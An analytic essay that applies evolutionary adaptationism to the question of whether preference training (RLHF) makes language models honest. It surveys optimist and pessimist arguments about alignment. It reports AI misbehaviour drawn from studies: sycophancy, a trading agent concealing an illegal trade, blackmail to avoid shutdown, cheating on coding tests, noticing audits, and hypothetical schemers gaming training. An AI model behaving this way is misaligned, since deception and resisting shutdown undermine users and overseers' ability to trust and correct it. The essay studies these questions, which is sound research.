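# Does preference training select for helpful and honest models? Adaptationist reasoning in the optimistic case for alignment

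## Preference training and adaptationist explanation

Preference training adjusts a language model to produce answers that people, or a model standing in for them, rate above alternatives. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text, and it is one reason a chatbot answers a question instead of continuing it. Some researchers who are optimistic about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend) hold that it also shapes a model's character. They argue that because raters reward help and candour, training produces models that really are helpful and honest.

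A typical adaptationist explanation is "This model is honest because raters rewarded honesty." It attributes the model's honesty to a history of scoring in which honest answers did better than dishonest ones, and it implies that the model would be less honest if raters had not cared about honesty. It does not describe the machinery inside the network that produces honest answers. Biologists explain an arctic animal's thick fur in the same way, by the survival of its better-insulated ancestors. Heavy reliance on such explanations is called adaptationism, and biologists and philosophers have argued for nearly fifty years about when it is justified.

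### How preference training works

Developers first pretrain a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one, and the result is called a base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example of how such a model behaves. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplied the right name and then continued with text about senators, gambling legislation and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

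In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers then train the base model to imitate example answers to instructions. According to Lambert, this stage mostly teaches the question-and-answer format. It trains the model token by token on examples of what to write, but not on examples of what to avoid.

Next, raters compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers to predict which ones raters will prefer. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty limits this change by growing as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the SFT model. Developers need this limit because the score is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy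 objective". Optimizing too hard for it produces unwanted behaviors, including the familiar problem of needlessly long answers.

The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) achieves a similar result without the reward model by training the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains. Other methods replace the human judge. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers against a set of written principles, and the critiques supply the training signal, so the outcome depends on the quality of the principles. Many developers now add a stage that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. Preference training is therefore one of several influences on a finished assistant.

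### Spandrels and just-so stories

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin opened the modern debate with *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), in which they accused their colleagues of a "faith in the power of natural selection as an optimizing agent". They objected that adaptationists broke an organism into separate traits and proposed an adaptive story for each. If a trait looked less than optimal, adaptationists explained the shortfall as a compromise between competing demands, which they also attributed to selection.

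Their title refers to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering triangular surfaces that appear wherever a dome rests on rounded arches. The builders wanted a dome on arches, and the surfaces came with it, but mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the surfaces were made to hold the mosaics. Biologists now use "spandrel" for any trait that arose as a structural consequence of something else, even if it later became useful. The related charge of telling "just-so stories" takes its name from Rudyard Kipling's children's book, in which the elephant gets its trunk from a tug-of-war with a crocodile. The charge is that people accept a story only because it is plausible. Proposing a story is ordinary science, provided that somebody then tests it against rivals.

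The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith later argued in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (2001) that the two sides had been disagreeing about several things at once. He separated three views, each of which has a counterpart in AI training: a claim about how strong selection is, a claim about which questions matter most, and advice about method.

| Kind | Claim about evolution | Counterpart for AI training |
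|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Selection is the most powerful cause of organisms' traits, and knowing what it favoured largely suffices to predict them. | Knowing what the scoring favoured largely suffices to predict the traits of the finished model. |
| Explanatory | Apparent design is the big question in biology, and selection is the answer to it. | Helpfulness and honesty are the traits that most need explaining, and preference training explains them. |
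| Methodological | Biologists do best to begin by looking for adaptation. | Researchers who find a trait in a model do best to ask first what in the scoring favoured it. |

None of the three implies another. Godfrey-Smith's example is the biologist Richard Dawkins, who could accept that most genetic change at the molecular level is random drift and still regard selection as supremely important, because drift does not produce complex organs such as eyes. An optimist about AI could likewise grant that nearly all of a model's abilities come from pretraining, and hold that preference training accounts for the small part that matters for safety. That position is coherent, but the importance of that part is not evidence that preference training has a strong effect on it.

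Only the empirical claim can be tested directly. Godfrey-Smith describes one method, which is to find a species that is closely related to a second but lives like a third, and see which of the two it resembles. Researchers can make the same comparison under better control with language models. They can train two copies of one base model on different sets of preference data, train a second base model on one of those sets, and see whether the finished models are more alike when they share a base model or when they share preference data.

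In *One Kind of Adaptationism*, Novick disputes the threefold division. Novick argues that the three claims may be logically independent, but that nobody can justify the empirical or methodological kind, in a form strong enough to exclude its rivals, without first assuming that adaptation is the question that matters. The argument depends on the alternatives that a "why" question leaves unstated. "Why did this trait evolve?" may mean "why this trait and not the other variants that were present?", which selection can explain. It may also mean "why this trait and not variants that never arose?", which selection cannot explain because it never acted on those variants. Treating the first answer as an explanation of the trait as such already assumes that the second question is minor.

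The point applies closely to RLHF, where scoring acts only on answers that the model already produces with some probability. Scoring may explain why a model admits uncertainty when it could have bluffed, but not why a well-judged admission was among the candidate answers. That explanation has to come from pretraining and SFT. Novick's larger conclusion, that there is only one kind of adaptationism, depends on reserving the word for views bold enough to rule out their competitors, and Novick openly compares the argument to the "No True Scotsman" move. Godfrey-Smith's modest empirical claims can still be held without calling them adaptationism, and these are the claims that evidence about training can settle.

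### Selection of and selection for

Even where scoring did shape a model, we still need to identify which property it favoured. The philosopher Elliott Sober introduced the standard distinction in 1984 and restated it in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008). There is selection *for* a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection *of* a trait when organisms that have it do better on average, whatever the cause.

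Sober illustrates the difference between "selection for" and "selection of" with a child's toy, which Luque (2016) describes in detail in *From Toys to Games*. Balls of several sizes start at the top of a container with four platforms, and the holes in the platforms get narrower towards the base. When the toy is shaken, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. These balls also happen to be green, but they get through because of their size, not their colour, so there is selection for smallness and selection of greenness.

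Thorough answers tend to be long. If raters value thoroughness, there is selection for thoroughness and selection of length. If length itself impresses them, there is selection for length and selection of thoroughness. A record of which answers won may fit both accounts equally well. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010) explains how biologists distinguish between such accounts. Hearts pump blood and also make noise. To learn which of the two helps an animal survive, one would muffle the noise while the pumping continued, or stop the pumping and keep the noise. Similarly, one could offer raters padded answers that say little and short answers that leave nothing out. To test for honesty, one could offer them true answers that sound doubtful and false answers that sound authoritative.

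The toy is misleading in one respect, because it sorts the balls without changing them, as Luque points out. Sober intended this, and compared selection to a class that admits only children who can already read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but not how any child learned. Preference training sorts answers, as the toy sorts balls, but it also alters the network that produced them. A complete explanation of an honest model would have to cover both which answers were preferred and how training on them changed the network, and two quite different internal changes could make the same answers more probable.

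### Rivals to an adaptationist explanation

An explanation by selection earns belief by doing better than the alternatives. Three are worth checking for any trait of a language model.

The trait may be inherited from an earlier stage of training, in which case it should already appear, at about its final strength, before preference training begins. There is evidence of this for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage in three models whose developers had released the intermediate versions, and found it largely in place by the end of SFT. It may begin even earlier. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of the open model OLMo 2 in which sensitivity to a suggested answer appeared within the first few billion tokens of pretraining.

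An adaptationist might reply that developers chose the SFT examples for their quality, so traits inherited from them are also products of selection. The biologist Ernst Mayr answered Gould and Lewontin similarly in 1983, observing that selection played some part in all their supposed alternatives. This reply keeps the word "selection" but gives up the claim that raters' preferences made a model honest, because it allows that the honesty came from examples written before any rater compared two answers.

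A trait may also be a by-product of training for another trait, like a spandrel in biology. Suppose raters like a warm tone and don't care whether the model agrees with the user, but in the text the model learned from, warm people mostly agree with those they are talking to. Training for warmth would then also make the model agree more. The sign of a by-product is that it increases during training even though raters show no preference for it when an experimenter separates it from the trait they like.

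A model's traits can also arise by chance, through the order of the training examples, the random sampling of answers or the particular raters who happened to be at work. Such a trait would appear in some training runs and not in others, even with the same data and scoring rule. Unlike biologists, who can seldom rerun a lineage, developers can rerun training, though the cost discourages them from doing so with large models.

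Each of these explanations can be partly right. A tendency may begin in pretraining, strengthen in SFT, and grow a little more in preference training because raters like it. In that case, the useful question is how much each stage contributed.

### Sycophancy as a test case

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes or feels at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Earlier definitions were narrower. The best known, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) attributes to Sharma and colleagues, covers responses that match a user's beliefs rather than the truth. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) drop the requirement of factual error. They count a response as sycophantic only if the user gives a cue (such as a stated opinion or a flattering self-description), the response shifts towards that cue, and the shift damages what they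 call epistemic integrity, for instance by leaving a shaky premise unexamined. Comforting a grieving user meets the first two conditions but not the third, so they do not count it as sycophancy. Their pilot covered only 48 items, too few to show that annotators can apply the definition reliably at scale.

"Sycophancy" may cover more than one trait. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates agreement from praise. A model shows sycophantic agreement if it accepts a user's statement that 18 − 12 = 5, and sycophantic praise if it calls the user fantastic, whether or not the user's arithmetic is right. Gould and Lewontin raised the same worry about dividing an organism into traits. If agreement and praise have separate causes, the question of whether training selected for sycophancy has no single answer, and a result about one need not hold for the other.

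Adaptationist reasoning predicts sycophancy as readily as it predicts honesty. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models that serve users' well-being, explains sycophancy this way, arguing that models learned to affirm because labels rewarded affirmation. Anyone who infers that models are honest because raters rewarded honesty needs a reason not to infer sycophancy in the same way.

### The strong-selection assumption

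The inference from "raters rewarded honest answers" to "the model is honest and will stay honest" requires four more premises, which together make up the strong-selection assumption.

*Reach* is the premise that training acts on everything inside the model that drives behaviour, including what the model does not display. For example, part of a network might register whether anyone is likely to check an answer, but have no effect on the text during training. Training acts on that part anyway if reach holds. Otherwise, the part survives intact and may affect behaviour later.

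The second premise, *accuracy*, is that the trait scored in training is the one developers want. A finding by Sharma and colleagues, summarised in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), is evidence against it. In preference data from the AI company Anthropic, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people would choose. Scoring that rewards agreement favours honesty only when the user is right.

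*Dominance* applies empirical adaptationism to training. It is the claim that the scoring, and not the model that training started from, explains the traits of the finished model. Yang and colleagues tested sycophancy in SmolLM3, a small open model. The base model sided with a user's stated opinion 71.4% of the time, and the rate rose to 91.8% after SFT. It was still 91.8% after preference training, so dominance fails for this trait in this model. The result could differ for honesty, or for sycophancy in much larger models.

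*Carry-over* is the premise that a trait favoured in training persists in situations unlike training. Raters usually judge a short exchange. A model that scores well for gently correcting a user's mistaken belief in its first reply may behave differently after hours of conversation with someone who is frightened and increasingly detached from reality. *Position* describes reports of such conversations, in which the assistant kept affirming the user's interpretation and never offered a mundane explanation.

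## The optimistic arguments and the assumptions they need

Optimists argue from how the training algorithm works, what dog breeders have achieved, what a model has already learned from human writing, or how chatbots have improved from one version to the next. They seldom state the strong-selection assumption explicitly. Some of these arguments assume that training has great power over a model's motives, while others require so little of training that they don't need all four premises.

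### Gradient descent and the secret plot

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose gave an early and much-debated statement of the position in *AI is easy to control* (2023), where they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They compare training an AI to raising a child. Parents and teachers cannot adjust a child's brain directly, so they set examples and use rewards and punishments, and most people still grow up reasonably kind. Developers can read and alter every connection in a network. Pope and Belrose argue that if crude tools work fairly well on people, much better tools should work very well on AI.

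The better tool is gradient descent, the algorithm developers use to train neural networks. For each weight (a number that sets the strength of a connection), it calculates how a slight change would affect the score on the current examples, then moves the weight a little in the direction that improves the score. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) quotes the central passage. Pope and Belrose write that if a model were secretly planning to kill its user, gradient descent would make this less likely, because the circuitry behind the plot could be "dismantled and reconfigured into circuits that directly improve performance". They also write that, for AIs, "we are the innate reward system", meaning that developers decide what counts as good performance.

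With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. Gradient descent changes every weight in the direction that improves the training score.
2. A secret plot occupies circuitry that would improve the score if it did something else, so gradient descent takes the plot apart (reach).
3. Developers choose the score, and it rewards the traits they want (accuracy).
4. Training outweighs any other motives the model started with (dominance), and the rewarded motives persist after training ends (carry-over).
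5. Therefore the finished model has no hidden hostile aims, and it has the motives its developers rewarded.

The mathematics of gradient descent only partly supports the claim about reach. In its simplest form, each step changes a weight *w* by −η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model did, and η is a small step size. If changing *w* slightly would not affect the model's output on the training examples, the derivative is zero and *w* stays the same. Gradient descent can alter a plot that the network computes during training, because the neurons involved are active and a small change in their outgoing connections could reduce the loss. But a disposition to turn hostile on a cue that never occurs in training may involve neurons that stay inactive throughout, which gradient descent would not directly alter.

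A plot might also survive because it is useful. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* describes a hypothetical model that has a goal unrelated to human welfare and understands that it must score well now to pursue that goal later. Such a model scores well because of its goal. Gradient descent would then improve its skill at scoring well and leave the goal alone, since many different goals would lead to equally good answers. Pope and Belrose assume that a plot reduces performance, so their argument is much weaker against a plot that motivates the model to score well.

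The AI researcher Sam Marks accepted more of the argument in a comment on Byrnes's essay. Marks agreed that gradient-based training probably makes it harder for a model to sustain thinking that doesn't improve its score. But Marks objected that the ratings can be inaccurate, because raters reward answers that look good to them, which may not be the answers they would want if they knew everything the model knew. Training could then favour a model that makes subtle errors its raters miss. Human values being easy for a network to learn would not prevent this, because the wrong goal would earn a higher score. Developers might stop training before the model had learned to deceive, but Marks wanted a better argument that such a model would be reliable enough. Marks also expected the problem to arrive late and perhaps suddenly, because tricking a rater earns a reward only once a model can do it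 well.

Marks added a case in which the problem remains even if the ratings are perfectly honest. Suppose a model knows that a thumbs-up button determines its reward, and people press the button exactly when they are happy. Nothing in the ratings distinguishes a model that cares about happy people from one that cares about the button. This is the same problem as in the small green balls example, and more thorough training on the same ratings would not solve it.

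Byrnes, a safety researcher who expects future AI to learn more as brains do, doubted that the argument would apply to such systems at all. A person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain does not necessarily overwrite it. Byrnes guessed that this is because brains edit desires with a much cruder learning rule than gradient descent. A brain-like AI would also keep learning while in use, so it would soon differ slightly from the system that was tested. Byrnes asked Pope and Belrose to disavow the essay in advance for any future AI whose training differs meaningfully from that of current language models.

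In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Belrose disagreed, saying that the argument works for almost any kind of AI, as long as developers align it by adjusting its internals directly instead of relying on incentives and clever prompts. She said developers could include continued learning in their experiments and observe the results. They could also cut a system's reasoning short, make it explain itself in plain language, or restore an earlier version. Belrose also asked why anyone should expect the human reward system to overwrite all secret desires. That is a fair question, but it weakens the slogan about the innate reward system. If a reward system can leave secret desires in place, developers gain no assurance merely by taking over its role, and any assurance must come from gradient descent.

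The comparison with children has a further weakness. Byrnes attributes most human kindness to evolved drives, and finds crediting society with this kindness almost as odd as crediting it with our four-chambered hearts. If that is right, most people turning out well is not evidence that crude training works. Ratings do not reproduce those drives either, because they record adults' preferences, which differ from innate drives as an adult's sense of humour differs from whatever in the brain first makes a baby laugh.

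Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued against carry-over in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023). He expects AI systems to care about things that coincide with what people want in training but diverge from it once circumstances and abilities change. On this view, good behaviour so far is hardly reassuring. Someone who had trained squirrels to reproduce could report excellent results and still learn nothing about whether cleverer squirrels would invent birth control. Pope's reply dismissed all such comparisons with evolution and complained that Soares had misread "white box", which Pope and Belrose's essay uses for a network whose weights are open to adjustment. They meant that direct access to the weights gives developers control even if they have no idea how the network functions. This corrects the misreading, but control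 during training is not yet evidence about behaviour afterwards.

### "You do get what you train for"

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a broader claim. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and they wrote the essay against Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which argues that nobody can predict what motives training will produce. Their positive argument is short:

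1. Natural selection can shape a brain only through the genome, which contains nothing of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network that produces the behaviour (reach).
2. Adjustment this fine makes behaviour follow closely and predictably from the training (dominance), including behaviour in situations that training did not cover (carry-over).
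3. Developers train models to be helpful and honest (accuracy).
4. Therefore the models will be helpful and honest.

Barnett and colleagues distinguish training a network from training an algorithm that then trains a network. Anyone doing the second should expect surprises, because much happens between the objective and the behaviour. They count evolution as the second kind and gradient descent as the first, along with human learning, which also acts directly on the connections that produce behaviour. For example, if a child grows up in a culture where everyone thinks lending at interest is immoral, one can predict with confidence that the child will think so as an adult.

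This comes close to empirical adaptationism about AI. The premise about parameters is true, but it does not establish that claim. Control over every parameter means that training can install almost any mechanism. It does not determine which mechanism training installs when several give the same answers on the training examples, and more adjustable parameters usually mean more ways to produce those answers. For example, a model that is always honest and a model that is honest only when someone could check may both fit the data perfectly.

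The word "train" is also ambiguous. If it covers everything a model learns from, including the trillions of words used in pretraining, then it is hardly surprising that behaviour follows from training, because little else could be responsible. But in that sense the claim does not support the inference from "raters rewarded honesty" to "the model is honest". The moneylending example fits the broad sense better, since a child in such a culture mostly absorbs what everyone around it says and does. The example would also test whether that learning carries over to new settings only if the adult moved somewhere like a city where banks are common.

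As evidence for carry-over, Barnett and colleagues point to daily experience. Millions of people use these models in situations that never appeared in the training data, often with new tools attached, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting against humanity. This is good evidence against crude and frequent plotting, but it is weaker evidence of honesty. Barnett and colleagues themselves list sycophancy among the most plausible future risks, alongside reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring), because existing systems already show both. This is consistent with their argument, since if raters reward flattery and models flatter, developers have got what they trained for. But getting what they trained for is then reassuring only to the extent that the ratings are accurate.

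### The comparison with dog breeding

Optimists who compare training to selective breeding put the developers' choices at the centre:

1. Breeders decided which animals reproduced and in what surroundings. Developers likewise decide what a model reads and which answers earn a reward (accuracy).
2. Breeding for companionship overcame much of the wolf in dogs and left them well suited to human company (dominance).
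3. Gradient descent is the more precise instrument. It adjusts each weight on each example, whereas a breeder has to wait for a useful variant to turn up, and a language model can represent ideas such as human welfare that no genome spells out.
4. Therefore developers who reward good conduct can expect models at least as well disposed towards people as dogs are.

Those who draw the comparison cite physical changes as well as behaviour. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and seeing a human face triggers a strong release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression. The comparison with dogs also works better than the one with children. Human brains sometimes reward cruelty, cheating and lying, which parents can't change, whereas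 developers have no fixed reward system to work around and can reward whatever conduct they like.

Proponents of the comparison with dog breeding concede that developers may reward the wrong conduct. Companies want users to enjoy their products, but a model trained for enjoyable conversation may go along with a user's delusions when it ought to question them. The fault then lies in the objective, since the training did what its designers asked. Dog breeders who wanted flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe, because selection for the face was also selection of the bad airway that came with it.

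The evidence from dogs also comes almost entirely from the kind of life people bred them for, since most dogs still live in the homes and fields where breeders judged their conduct. A conclusion about their conduct in these familiar surroundings therefore needs no reach and little carry-over, but a conclusion about far more capable systems needs both. Even sympathetic writers hesitate here, because a dog with superhuman intelligence might decide that it would be happier with owners more devoted than humans, and create them.

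### Values already learned from text

If a model has already learned good values from human writing, preference training does not have to create them. Pope and Belrose also gave an early version of this argument. In passages that *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* quotes, they reason that values almost everyone in a society shares cannot be very complicated, since children learn them within a few years. They conclude that an AI should learn morality before it becomes powerful, and will then want help in staying moral.

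By 2026 the argument had wide support. *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), an article in Transformer, traces the change. In 2019, when a leading system, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing millions of games against itself, prominent researchers were still debating whether AI could ever learn human values. Then developers began to pretrain models on human text. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that models "inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations" from that stage. Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, goes further, arguing that models learn what is good and bad from pretraining and that a little further training quickly pushes them towards the good. Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety soon afterwards, having concluded that more speculative work on alignment was pointless.

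The most developed account of the mechanism comes from Anthropic. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters, because it cannot predict a story, a speech or a quarrel on a web forum without modelling the people involved. Later training then refines one character, the Assistant. They do not claim that this makes alignment easy, but an optimist can build on it:

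1. A model that predicts human writing well has to represent the people in it, including what they want and how decent people behave.
2. It can therefore already produce a helpful and honest character, along with many others.
3. Reusing this character is an easier way for the network to earn high scores than constructing a new agent from nothing.
4. The scoring picks out this character and not a different one (accuracy), and the character behaves consistently in new situations (carry-over).
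5. Therefore a modest amount of preference training is enough to produce a helpful and honest assistant.

The evidence for the mechanism is good. When researchers trained a model to put security flaws into answers to ordinary coding questions, it also began to express a desire to harm people, which nothing in the training rewarded. Marks and colleagues explain this by the sort of character that would sabotage a user's code unasked, which is plausibly a malicious one. When researchers used the same examples but had the user ask for insecure code, the wider malice did not appear, presumably because a perfectly helpful character would also comply. Research on the internals of models also supports the mechanism. One study found a direction in a network's activity that marks how Assistant-like it is at a given moment, and found the same direction in the base model, where it seems to represent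 helpful human professionals.

On this account, training favours the kind of character that would give the rewarded answer. Developers who want a model to keep its instructions confidential can train it to claim ignorance of them or to reply that it cannot discuss them. Both answers keep the secret, but Marks and colleagues predict that training the model to claim ignorance would also make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a rater who rewards one pleasing falsehood may strengthen a dishonest character, with effects far beyond that answer.

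An optimist who relies on pretraining gives up dominance and most of the adaptationist explanation. On this view, the model is honest mainly because its training text includes honest people. The optimist no longer needs reach either, provided that only the simulated character drives the model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether this is so. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is like an alien actor that could stop playing the character. Their evidence is mixed. Outside the chat format, a trained model mostly continues text as a base model would. Given only a request for a poem about cats, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also asked to continue a *user's* message about a coin toss, in which heads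 meant the Assistant would solve a probability problem and tails meant it would help poison a city's water. The model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across many such tosses, its base model gave the two outcomes about equal odds. The Assistant's preferences evidently affected text outside its own turns. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and think it may become less complete as developers do more training after pretraining.

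Soares objects that the argument confuses knowing with caring. Everyone agrees that a capable AI will understand what people want, he argues, and the hard part is making it act on that understanding. Pope replied under Soares's post that the argument had always claimed both that human values are easy for a network to learn and that they are easy to connect to its decisions, so an AI would be aligned before it was capable enough to be dangerous. The persona account partly supports Pope, because a network that simulates a caring character will do what such a character would do. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* raises the harder problem that the old goals may be lost later in training, when more capable mechanisms replace the network's simple ones. Nothing in particular makes training preserve those goals if the new mechanisms can score well with different ones.

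A more immediate difficulty is that human writing contains every kind of character, including flatterers. In its *persona selection model*, an account of the same theory for general readers, Anthropic describes human-like behaviour as the default for AI assistants, and admits that it would not know how to train one that was not human-like. But human-like behaviour includes flattery. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the research organisation LawZero, argues that a model that learns to imitate people plausibly picks up their drives, and that RLHF makes this worse by rewarding answers for their effect on the person judging them. So although the optimistic argument requires little of training, it still needs ratings accurate enough to distinguish honest advice from flattery.

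An example from Garriga-Alonso shows how difficult that can be. In a test by Apollo Research, a ChatGPT-based trading agent under heavy pressure to deliver results received a tip about a coming merger, bought 2,000 shares and covered up the illegal trade. Garriga-Alonso argues that the agent was following its managers' evident wishes, and notes that such misconduct fell to nearly 0% when its instructions strongly discouraged it. This is reasonable evidence that the model does what people seem to want, but poor evidence that it is honest. An assistant that breaks the law and hides it because its boss seems to want it to is being obliging, as one would expect if training had selected for pleasing people.

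### Finding and fixing faults

No single round of training has to succeed if developers can correct its results in the next. This is how engineers made cars and aeroplanes safer, and several optimists expect it to work for AI:

1. Developers discover a model's faults by testing and releasing it, while it is still too weak for those faults to be disastrous.
2. Fairly simple changes to the training remove the faults they discover.
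3. Capabilities grow gradually, so what works on one version mostly works on the next (carry-over).
4. Each well-behaved model can help people to oversee its successor.
5. Therefore models will become well behaved and remain so as they grow more powerful.

Barnett and colleagues cite the series from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which became far more controllable although nobody at OpenAI found a key solution to alignment. The company released models, saw what went wrong and patched it. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where Jan Leike leads an alignment team. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) recalls being nervous in early 2025, when models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning cheated on coding tests, lied, and resorted to blackmail in tests to avoid being shut down. Anthropic then measured its models with automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour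 from the model under test and another judges the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models released that May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. To reduce blackmail and similar behaviour, the team added example answers, new training prompts and synthetic data for the reward model. The rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

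These results do not require training to have reach, or the original scoring to be accurate. They do show a limited kind of dominance, since small, targeted additions overrode what the models had been inclined to do. But the whole process is another round of selection, this time among versions of a model, and it favours versions that pass the audit. A version may pass because it behaves well or because it can tell that it is being audited. Leike's team investigated this with Opus 4.5 and found a set of training data that made the model much more alert to being tested. They removed that data, and the finished model was less alert and better behaved. Leike concludes that such awareness accounts for only a small part of the improvement. This is the right sort of experiment because it changes how alert the model is to testing and tracks how well it behaves.

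Correcting a model's faults works as long as people can recognise them. Leike says current alignment work is "on easy mode" because researchers can still read and understand what models produce. Even colleagues who are more worried agree that alignment has gone fairly well so far. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, calls most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. These colleagues worry about systems whose work nobody can check. Transformer reports that Amodei thinks trouble is particularly likely when models go from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because they then have many more ways to hide what they do. Corrections that worked on weaker models may therefore fail after that point.

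Pope and Belrose answered that each generation of controllable AI can help to control the next, indefinitely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, pointed out in a comment on Byrnes's essay that this depends on what "control" means. If each generation can make sure that its successor shares its aims, the argument holds. But if each can only monitor its successor closely enough to get useful work out of it safely, every model above human level might be waiting for tasks too difficult for people to check, and nothing in the process would reveal it. Marks agreed, and called this probably the biggest point of disagreement with Pope and Belrose.

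Under Leike's more modest plan, people would build just one model, about as good as they are at alignment research. They would check its work, which is in their own field, and leave it to work out how to align its successors. A reader of Leike's essay replied that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, while copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes. One of these could be sycophancy, and a model inclined to tell its supervisors what they hoped to hear would be least reliable when they asked whether their methods were working.

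All five arguments depend on accurate ratings or accurate tests, so evidence that people reward agreeable answers over true ones is relevant even to the arguments that don't assume training achieves much.

| Argument | Reach | Accuracy | Dominance | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent dismantles secret plots (Pope and Belrose) | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Adjusting every parameter ties behaviour to training (Barnett and colleagues) | Needed | Needed | Needed, unless "training" includes pretraining | Needed |
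| Developers choose what to reward, as dog breeders did | Needed only for unfamiliar settings | Needed | Needed | Needed only for unfamiliar settings |
| Pretraining has already supplied good values | Not needed if the simulated character is all that drives behaviour | Needed, to pick an honest character over a flattering one | Not needed | Needed, and the consistency of characters is a reason to expect it |
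| Developers find and fix faults | Not needed if tests expose what training missed | Needed in the tests, if not in the original scoring | Needed only for correcting known faults | Needed, from tests to real use and from weaker models to stronger ones |

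## Whether optimists rely on assumptions they reject in pessimistic arguments

Some of the optimists who expect training to produce honest models also accuse pessimists of overestimating what training can do. Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, does both, writing that gradient descent "directly optimizes over values / cognition" and later that training a network on an objective almost never gives it the goal of maximising that objective. These statements look inconsistent, but whether they are depends on which pessimistic arguments they are meant to answer, because those arguments make different assumptions about training.

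### Three pessimistic arguments

The reward-seeking argument holds that reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the most reward, and that a system that wants reward and knows how to get it will do well at almost any task. Training should therefore tend to produce reward-seekers, which choose actions because they will score well, even when the user or developer wants something else. A capable reward-seeker might get more reward by deceiving its raters, or by seizing the computer that records the score, than by doing its work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in 2014 that reinforcement learning tends inherently towards this kind of failure. The argument assumes that selection is strong enough to make reward itself the model's goal.

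The evolution argument assumes nearly the opposite. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, which criticises the argument, summarises it as follows. Evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives. Humans did not end up pursuing genetic fitness, and many use contraception. So developers who optimise an AI for human values should not expect it to pursue human values. Yudkowsky's example is ice cream, which contains more sugar, salt and fat than anything our ancestors ate and appeals to us more than the foods they evolved to like. On this view, selection is weak, or at least badly aimed, because it shapes what creatures do without making them pursue what it selects for.

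A schemer is a model that behaves well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) quotes a version of the counting argument by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. In this version, a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, whereas almost any long-term goal could lead a schemer to earn it. In this sense, there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, so other things being equal we should expect training to find a schemer. The looser version, which Carlsmith trusts more, is only that a model could end up scheming in many ways and that this possibility deserves real weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Both versions assume that training determines how a model behaves during training but not which goals it has.

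### Turner on reward

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, answered the reward-seeking argument in 2022 by arguing that reward is not the optimization target. In the algorithms Turner meant, including those used for RLHF, reward controls how strongly each update reinforces the behaviour that came before it. Turner proposed replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to avoid suggesting that the system must enjoy it.

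Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is presumably processing information about the rubbish and the bin at the time, so each press strengthens those computations. If the robot later works out that the button causes the updates, it still has no motive to press it, because its training never reinforced a concern with button presses. A robot that cared about tidying might avoid the button, since pressing it could turn the robot into something that no longer tidied. By Turner's demanding standard, a true reward optimiser must reliably prefer getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward.

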